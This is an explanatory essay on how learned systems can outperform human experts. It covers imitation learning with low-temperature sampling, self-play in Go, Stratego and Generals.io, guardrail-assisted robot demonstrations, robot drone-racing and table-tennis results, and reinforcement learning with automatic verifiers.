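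Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses 100 of its 1,000 predictions. The expert improves the total only if more than 50 of those 100 predictions were wrong, although only 20% of the formula's predictions are wrong overall. A fact like a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague feeling that this case is different probably doesn't.

In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

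Experts do sometimes know relevant facts that a formula lacks. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring formula did, perhaps because the examination revealed such facts. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding these facts to the formula, and note that a later version of the same scoring system beat doctors' judgement at predicting survival. Recht warns, however, that relying heavily on formulas can erode practitioners' expertise, leaving fewer people able to spot what a formula is missing.

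### Imitating many people at once

A model that writes text or plays chess by imitation gives a probability to each possible next word or move. Training brings these probabilities closer to what people wrote or played. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a model can do better than the people it imitates.

In their definition, k experts produce the training data. Expert i has a rule fᵢ(y|x), the probability of giving output y to input x. A reward r(x, y) measures how good the output is, and R(f) is the average reward of a rule f over a set of test inputs. A model f̂ trained on the experts' outputs achieves transcendence if

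R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum is over all k experts. Beating the average expert is not enough.

If each expert is equally likely to have answered any given input, a model that has unlimited data and learns perfectly will learn the mixture f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). The mixture's average reward is the average of the experts' average rewards, so R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ), which can't exceed the largest R(fᵢ). If three experts are right 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

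The model can do better by favouring its most likely outputs than by choosing outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Developers usually control this with a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures increasingly favour the most likely output. Close to zero, the model picks that output almost every time.

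Suppose an expert choosing among ten options knows the right answer but is careless 40% of the time and then picks at random. The expert is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the time and picks each wrong option 4% of the time. A model that copies these probabilities is also right 64% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become proportional to 0.64² = 0.4096 for the right answer and 0.04² = 0.0016 for each of the nine wrong ones, so the model is right about 97% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, its accuracy approaches 100%, even though it learned only from an expert who is wrong 36% of the time.

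When a system learns from several experts, choosing its most likely output is like taking a vote among them. If each expert is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often as the group grows.

| Number of independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 11 | 75.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% |

### The chess experiment

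Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a fairly small network of 50 million parameters. They trained it to continue written records of Lichess games one character at a time, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Three versions learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers rated each version from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

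At a temperature close to zero, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1000 would expect to score only about 5% against the first version. At a temperature of 1, neither version beat the best players in its data, as the proof implies.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. On average, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. Weak players often make reasonable moves until a blunder loses the game. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is rare in the data, and a model that picks the most common move avoids it.

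The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. They found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. However, they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

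Another possible explanation is that a small network that isn't given the board position can't play much above a 1500 rating, whatever games it learns from. This would also explain why the two weaker data sets led to about the same rating. Training larger networks on the same games would help to separate the explanations. Either way, the improvement comes from removing mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that the model finds ideas a human expert could not.

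### Denoising, selection and generalisation

A model can also combine people's knowledge in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model trained to imitate people can outperform them. Denoising removes scattered mistakes, as in the chess experiment. Selection relies on each person for the subjects they know best. Generalisation combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

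The researchers tested all three with a large network of facts about fictional people and places. They created artificial experts who knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, then trained language models on short texts by these experts. Because the facts were made up, the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer, and the other 80 were split among many false ones. The true answer can therefore be the most common one even though most experts are wrong. When the model instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

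Selection can work even when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, as long as they write less about it than the people who know it. Take a lawyer who is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor with the opposite record. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that copies the mixture also gets 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. It beats both people without any change in temperature. The proof that a mixture can't win doesn't apply here, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question.

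Abreu and colleagues varied how strongly their artificial experts preferred subjects they knew. With enough experts and a strong preference, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This is probably closer to how a chatbot comes to know more law than most doctors and more medicine than most lawyers.

Generalisation was much harder. Each test question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a book's author when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew where that writer was born. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, gave 20% accuracy. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that individual experts could answer, the model reached 34%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%.

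The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. When the researchers let it write out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing that step turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones. The experiment used artificial experts and a small model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform. It is better evidence that knowing two facts and combining them are separate abilities.

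### Learning from demonstrations that people can barely give

A system that learns by imitation normally needs examples of success. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) covers robot tasks for which human operators could provide almost no such examples. The operators used virtual-reality equipment to control a robot in three tasks: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker from one hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. In ten attempts at each task, they succeeded once with the marker and never with the other two.

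Operators who can't do a task can often say what goes wrong, for example that the plate tilts when the robot carries it. The researchers had an AI coding agent write guardrails, pieces of code that check each command and limit it if it is likely to cause a failure. When the robot is carrying the plate, for instance, the code keeps the robot's two hands at nearly the same height. The agent revised the code twice after studying recordings of the operators' attempts. The researchers then trained policies on both successful and failed attempts made with guardrails, and tested the policies with the guardrails on and off.

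| Successes in ten attempts | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator with guardrails written by a human expert | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Operator with the agent's best guardrails | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Trained policy, guardrails off | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trained policy, guardrails on | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Guardrails improved both the training data and the finished policy. A policy trained on the operators' unaided attempts succeeded in at most two of ten attempts, even with the guardrails on. Without guardrails, a policy's small errors can also build up, as they often do in imitation learning. Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely, so the difference between 4 and 6 successes with the wine could easily be luck, though the difference between 0 and 7 with the tomatoes is unlikely to be.

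The trained policies beat the operators working alone, but not the operators with guardrails. Song and colleagues did not compare the policies with people using their own hands, and most people could carry a plate of tomatoes across a table that way. The remote controls made these tasks nearly impossible to demonstrate, and the guardrails supplied knowledge that the demonstrations lacked. The method is useful for training robots, but the results are weak evidence of superhuman skill at carrying plates.

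### When there is little to gain from consistency

If a company says that its system beats experts because it is more consistent, the simplest check is to give the experts some of the same cases twice. Half the average squared difference between their two answers estimates the squared noise, provided that they don't remember the first answer. In the teacher example, this would be about 16. If it is close to zero, a model of the expert has little noise to remove. This may be true of weather forecasters. Kaufmann and Wittmann's review includes four tasks in which people forecast temperature or rainfall, and replacing the forecasters with models of themselves brought no gain in any of them.

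Shared errors are harder to detect, because the experts agree with one another. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60% of the time on average. On 80% of the questions, each judge has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20%, a common misconception reduces that chance to 20%. The majority is right almost every time on the first group and wrong almost every time on the second, so its accuracy is about 80%, and adding more judges can't raise it above that. On the second group, a model that learns the majority answer does worse than a typical judge, who is right 20% of the time. Detecting this requires comparing the model's answers with actual outcomes separately for each type of question.

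A lack of diversity has the same effect. A hundred trainees who all learned from the same supervisor may provide little more information than the supervisor alone. To test for this, a developer can compare the model's scores at a temperature of 1 and a temperature near zero. If the people in the data made many scattered mistakes, the score should be noticeably higher at the lower temperature. If the scores are about the same, there were probably few such mistakes to remove.

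Averaging judgements can reduce accuracy when one person is much better than the rest. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and four colleagues are each right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right only about 80% of the time. A model that learns equally from all five and picks the likeliest answer will do about as well as that majority, which is better than the four colleagues but worse than the expert. Training on the expert alone would be better, but if the expert's mistakes are consistent, the model will learn them too and stay at 95%.

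## How learning from its own trials takes a system past human knowledge

A system that learns from its own trials can correct even the mistakes that experts make consistently, because the outcome of a trial doesn't depend on what experts believe. It can also run far more trials than a person could in a lifetime. The clearest evidence comes from games, where a trial takes almost no resources and the winner is clear from the rules.

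### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and the rules of Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the single neural network it used, written (p, v) = f(s). Given a board position s, the network returns a probability for each possible move (the list p) and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats three steps.

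1. Search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average value in the simulations so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the simulations have tried it. The simulations therefore start with the network's favourites but soon concentrate on whatever leads to good positions.
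2. Play. The program picks its move at random, with probabilities π that depend on how often the simulations tried each one. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. Train. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to the search's choices.

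Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities p of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and estimates the position's value v as 0.1. In the simulations, A leads to poor positions and B to good ones, so the search tries A 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times. At a temperature of 1, the search probabilities π are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the program goes on to win, the loss for this position is about 1.90, ignoring the small penalty. Training might change p to 0.40, 0.53 and 0.07 and v to 0.3, which reduces the loss to about 1.30. The next search from a similar position will start by favouring B and can look further ahead along that line.

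The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it examines later positions, where the consequences of a mistake are easier to see. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result. Once the network can evaluate late positions well, searches from earlier positions can use those evaluations, and the improvement gradually extends back towards the opening.

A program that imitates people has nothing more to learn from a position once it predicts their moves perfectly. AlphaGo Zero instead learns from the moves chosen by a search that uses its latest network, so a better network produces better examples to learn from. Training never uses human play, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Progress stops when the search finds no better moves, or when the network is too small to store what the search finds.

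AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better and was the stronger player at first, but the self-play version was beating it within a day.

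This comparison shows that self-play can produce a stronger player than pure imitation, but not whether human games are useful as a starting point. A second AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar method but also trained on human games. That suggests human games add little in the end, though Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board.

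Part of the program's strength comes from searching during play. The larger network was rated 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion. In 2018 the same group applied the method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero.

### Rediscovering human openings and dropping them

Go players learn standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki, which people have refined over centuries. AlphaGo Zero found many of them by itself. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 47 hours, it most often played one that professionals also use, but it later replaced this with a variation that people had not known. It learned ladders, a pattern of captures that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

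The rediscoveries make the new variations more credible, because a program that reaches the same sequences as generations of experts without seeing their games is probably learning something real about Go. David Silver, who led the work, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that top players have since studied and adopted the new joseki.

The earlier AlphaGo had already surprised professionals with Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. One win doesn't prove the move was good, but Silver says players now consider it reasonable. This version had started by learning from human games, and that did not prevent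 it from finding something new.

### Learning to play with hidden information

In Go, both players see the whole board, but in Stratego they hide the identities of their pieces. A player who always attacks with strong pieces and never bluffs is predictable, so good play has to be partly random. This makes self-play less stable. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps switching to the best reply to its own latest strategy will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever improving.

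Ataraxos, the Stratego program that beat Pim Niemeijer, avoids such cycles through regularisation, an extra term in the training loss that favours random play. In a simple version, a program maximises the expected value of its moves plus α times the randomness of its policy, so it chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the move's value. If two moves have values 1 and 0, the program picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 1, and more than 99% of the time when α is 0.2.

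Sokota and colleagues start with strong regularisation and large changes to the policy, then reduce both during training. The program improves quickly at first while still trying many kinds of move, and smaller changes later let it refine its play. When they weakened the regularisation too fast, the program made rapid gains but became predictable, learned little afterwards and was often easy to exploit. The program never reached its full strength if the regularisation was weakened too slowly.

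Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its 40 pieces and another to move them. A third, the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces by training on recorded self-play games, in which the identity of every piece is known. During a match, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its possible moves against them, and averages the results. It then makes one more adjustment to its policy, similar to those made in training, but only for the current move. In the match with Niemeijer, this took an average of 1.26 seconds per move.

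The belief network learned from games between copies of Ataraxos, so its estimates may be less accurate against people who play very differently. To reduce this, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a common way to make a network perform better on unfamiliar cases.

The main training run used 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week and produced 163 million games. The belief network needed four chips for another four days. Together they took 3,072 chip-hours, or about $6,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, which fits the researchers' figure of a few thousand dollars. This cost covers only the training of the final system, not the researchers' salaries. An earlier industrial project used about 500 times as much computing power and 30 times as many games for its main training run, but did not reach the level of the top human players.

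### Learning from wins and losses alone

The Generals.io agent also learned entirely from self-play, in seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs). Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for capturing territory or building a large army. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers combined self-play with expert games and hand-designed rewards, and reached only the top 25 on the public ladder.

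A player wins by capturing the opponent's base, which random moves rarely achieve on a full-size map, so a reward given only at the end of the game is hard to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult versions of the task. The two bases started 2 to 6 squares apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent making random moves, the distance increased, reaching 17 to 28 squares after five stages.

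Starting practice near the goal can make a long task easier to learn. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row and a random policy has a one in four chance of guessing each, it will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If it starts two steps from the goal, it will succeed about once in 16. After learning those two steps, the system can start four steps from the goal and has to discover only two new ones.

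The agent that played in public used a running average of its parameters. After each round of training, the program set this average to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the latest parameters. The average covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds, so it may preserve responses to strategies that the latest version no longer meets. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged version led the latest version by an average of 65 Elo points, an expected score of about 59%.

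### A lifetime of practice in 30 seconds

The researchers' simulator can run up to 42.8 million turns of Generals.io per second on one GPU. A turn lasts half a second in the online game, so a person who played eight hours a day for 60 years would play

60 × 365 × 8 × 3,600 × 2 ≈ 1.26 billion turns.

With random moves, the simulator gets through that many in about 30 seconds. Training is much slower because the network has to choose every move and then learn from the results. In one of the researchers' experiments, a GPU took about nine seconds to play and learn from 262,144 turns. At that rate, one GPU needs 12 hours to play a human lifetime's worth of turns, and four GPUs can play several dozen lifetimes' worth in a week.

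Sample efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and people seem to have much higher sample efficiency than the agent. Someone who played two hours a day for five years would play about 26 million turns. The agent probably played more than a thousand times as many. The comparison is rough because the best players' totals may be very different, but only a large error would close the gap. The comparison also leaves out what people know before their first game. They have already used maps, played other games and met opponents who bluff, while the agent's network started with random parameters.

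A learned system makes up for this with volume, and with copies that share everything they learn. In the Generals.io training, each GPU ran 512 games at once, and every game changed the same set of parameters. When 512 people play at once, each learns mainly from their own game, and passing on the lessons takes teaching, books and years of study.

Generating experience on this scale used to be very expensive. In 2019 OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. Unlike the Generals.io agent, it also relied on hand-designed rewards and a collection of past opponents. Dota 2 is much more complicated, though, so the falling cost isn't entirely due to better methods.

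### Will experience overtake human data?

When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, they hoped that similar techniques would help with problems such as protein folding and the search for new materials. By 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that systems would learn mainly from their own experience, and that this experience would eventually far exceed the human data used so far.

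In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. Those data also can't contain new theorems or inventions, because nobody has thought of them yet. Rewards based on human opinion have a similar limit, since an expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it may reject one that is better than their own. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. A language tutor's reward could depend on students' exam results, for example, and a health assistant's on users' sleep and resting heart rate. A system that learns this way also produces better data as it improves.

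"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof, a mathematics program, as its main example from outside games. The program started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated about 100 million more through trial and error. The paper also points out that a system trained to reason like the experts of 300 years ago would explain physics in Newton's terms, and that moving beyond those ideas took experiments.

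Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that systems trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The chess models described earlier beat every player they had learned from. But they did so by leaving out the players' mistakes, which fits a narrower claim that new ideas have to be tested against something other than human opinion. So far, experience has mostly supplemented human data, since the large models behind chatbots still learn from human text first. Silver also has a personal stake in the idea because he has founded his own AI company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

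### Slow trials, missing simulators and private conventions

Many tasks don't allow millions of trials. If a robot needed as many attempts at a one-minute task as AlphaGo Zero needed games, one robot working nonstop would take more than nine years. A thousand robots would take three and a half days, but someone would have to buy them, repair them and put everything back after each attempt. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and give the example of new drugs, which still need real trials however well they are designed.

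In other cases, a single bad trial could do too much damage. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, describes a panel discussion of whether a learned system could control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. The particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad explained that an error would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where mistakes are small.

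A simulator solves both problems, but only if someone can build an accurate one. This is possible for Stratego, whose rules fit on a page or two, but nobody can write down the rules for how a patient's illness will develop or how a customer will respond to an offer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems succeeded in simulators but never did so on open-ended problems in the real world. They propose that systems learn a model of the world from experience and plan with it, but such a model needs real trials to become accurate.

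Sparse rewards can be a problem even with a perfect simulator. A curriculum works when designers can make an easier version of the task, as with bases placed closer together, but an easier version of founding a company is less clear. Designers can also reward intermediate steps. In the Generals.io research, such rewards gave an average lead of 150 Elo points after a day of training and 90 after two days. They speed up learning, but their advantage may shrink with further training, and they can steer the system away from what its designers want.

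Cooperative tasks raise a different difficulty, because partners often depend on conventions. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. A program trained with a copy of itself will settle on one side and succeed every time. If half of all training runs settle on the left and half on the right, programs from two different runs will collide half the time. A program and a person might collide just as often. In a contest like Go, by contrast, an opponent's unexpected move isn't usually a failure of coordination.

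In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four policies together in simulated drone races. The policies learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking different lines around the track. But when each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Training against a varied group of opponents, including past versions of the policy and reckless drones trained to fly alone, raised this to about 90%.

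Training with varied artificial partners may not be enough to prepare a system to work with people, whose conventions come from a shared history. Ataraxos also set records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints, but a high score with artificial partners is weak evidence that it would understand a human partner's hints. To show that a system cooperates better than people do, researchers need to test it with human partners it has never played with.

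### Drone racing and table tennis

Geles and colleagues also flew their policy in real races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The policy had trained only in simulation, with 200 million interactions over 27 hours on one GPU. In solo flights, its best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds, compared with 17.11 for Schaepper. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing. He had finished all ten of his solo flights, and the researchers found that he took more risks when he was behind.

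The policy had much better information than Schaepper. A motion-capture system gave it the position and speed of every drone, while he had only the view from his drone's camera. The result shows superhuman racing in a specially equipped hall, against one champion and over a small number of races.

Public competitions have been closer. An autonomous drone called Swift first beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races in 2022, according to *MonoRace* (2026). In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology became the first to beat human champions in an international competition, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). But in January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, described in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). According to DroneDJ, each side had won four races before the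 drone hit a gate in the last one. Two roughly equal competitors would be expected to finish this close, so the 5–4 result is weak evidence of which was better.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, improved quickly. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, in results quoted by TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind*, but it could not beat professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight current or former ranked professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them. Outside umpires officiated only the matches against four of the players.

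| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |

Hirano estimated that Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could get past its defence. None of the players had faced Ace before, and Hirano said she couldn't read its intentions the way she could a person's. Repeated matches would show whether professionals can learn to beat it. These results support the claim that Ace plays at a professional level, but not that it is better than the best players.

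Some of Ace's advantage doesn't come from learning. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* puts the robot's reaction time at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres before Ace reacts, but 2.3 metres, most of the length of the table, before a person does. People make up for their slower reactions by anticipating the shot. Between 2025 and 2026 the company enlarged Ace's networks and retrained them, but it also made the simulator more accurate and fitted stronger motors, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from learning.

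Ace also depends on people for some of its experience. It practises in a simulator, partly against shots from real matches, so its developers needed stronger opponents to learn what professional shots look like. Other robots need even more help from their surroundings. The humanoid robots that played table tennis in Beijing in August 2026 relied on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

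### Does the task allow this kind of learning?

Before accepting experience as the explanation for a system's advantage, a buyer can check four things.

1. Cheap trials. Multiply the number of trials in training by the time and cost of each, and divide the time by the number of copies that can run at once. If the answer is decades or billions of pounds, the system must have learned mostly from something else, probably human examples.
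2. A faithful simulator. Ask how the developer compared it with reality. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and every square matched the real game on every turn. If a system's score keeps rising in simulation but not in real use, it is probably learning the simulator's errors.
3. Clear outcomes. Someone should be able to tell soon after each trial whether it succeeded, without relying on taste. An untrained system must also succeed occasionally, or have an easier version of the task to start with. Otherwise its score will stay flat however long it trains.
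4. Safe exploration. Find out what the worst possible trial would cost, and who would pay for it. If the developer had to forbid every risky action during training, the system has no experience of what happens after one, and a test that avoids the same situations will not reveal the problem.

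## How automatic checking turns many attempts into skill

A person can find the prime factors of 8,633 by hand by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, succeeding at the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. A verifier is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is right. With a verifier, a learned system can make a huge number of attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

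### How far repetition goes

If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a certain problem 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts. The user benefits only if a verifier picks out the right answer from the 64. If the model's success rate were 1 in 10,000, 64 attempts would give it a chance of only 0.6%, and it would need about 13,000 attempts to reach 73%.

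People can also retry a problem, but each attempt may take days, and most people give up after a few failures. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved a 50-year-old mathematical problem in under an hour, according to The Decoder. The mathematician Thomas Bloom suspects that the proof needed a small, counterintuitive change to an obvious approach. A person would probably have moved on after the obvious version failed, while the model kept trying variations. Bloom traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper, so persistence may have mattered more than originality.

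The gain from repetition depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@64 of 73%. A model that always solves the same 2% of problems and never the others has the same single-attempt score, but its pass@64 is still 2%.

It also depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a proportion f of wrong ones. The proportion of accepted answers that are right is then

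p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of the model's attempts are right, about 67% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1 in 10,000 attempts is right, that share falls to about 1%. Extra attempts don't change these proportions. A verifier is therefore useful on very hard problems only if it accepts wrong answers much more rarely than the model finds right ones.

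### Training on checked answers

Developers can also use a verifier to improve the model itself, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes the most common version, which compares a group of answers to the same problem.

1. Sample. The model writes several answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. Check. The verifier gives each answer a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
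3. Compare. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, A = (R − R̄)/(σ + ε). Here R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Adjust. The program changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update stops the probabilities from changing too much at once.

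If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is about 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

Each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so when an answer reaches the right number through a mistake and a lucky guess, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many problems this partly averages out, because good steps lead to right answers more often than bad steps do.

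When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% success rate produces at least one right answer in a group of eight about 15% of the time. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that happens in about one group in 1,250. So this kind of training can greatly raise a 2% success rate, but it rarely gets started on a problem the model almost never solves.

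### Does this training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually compare the trained model with its base model, the version before this training. A higher pass@1 means that single attempts succeed more often, while a higher pass@k at large k suggests that the trained model can solve problems the base model could not.

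Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1), but that the base model solved more problems than the trained one once each had hundreds of attempts per problem. According to Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue's team allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on two sets of competition mathematics, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The problems that only the trained model solved made up 0–1% of each set.

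Training can make a model better at ordinary problems and worse at hard ones. In a made-up test of 60 ordinary problems and 40 hard ones, the untrained model solves each ordinary problem 30% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves each ordinary problem 80% of the time. Its success rate on each hard problem falls to 0.05%, because it now concentrates on its usual methods and rarely tries the unusual ones that hard problems need.

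| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 48% |
| 8 | 63% | 60% |
| 64 | 89% | 61% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 65% |

Researchers call this concentration "sharpening". The trained model is the better choice for someone who asks each question once, but the base model is better for someone who can sample many answers and check them reliably.

Yang looked for new ability in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model and its base model wrote eight answers to every problem, under length limits of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. At the 4,000- and 8,000-token limits, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. On one group of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the base models reached 80%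 when the limit was 64,000 tokens.

When the base model had enough room to finish its answers, the trained models gained mostly by being right more often on problems the base could already solve. After subtracting problems that only the base solved, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Even this may overstate the gain, because a base model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so some "new" problems will be ones it could solve. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the reasoning. However, the main physics set left out problems that one base model never solved, which limited how much new ability could appear there, so Yang also tested 671 unfiltered problems.

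*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that sharpening can't be the whole explanation. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

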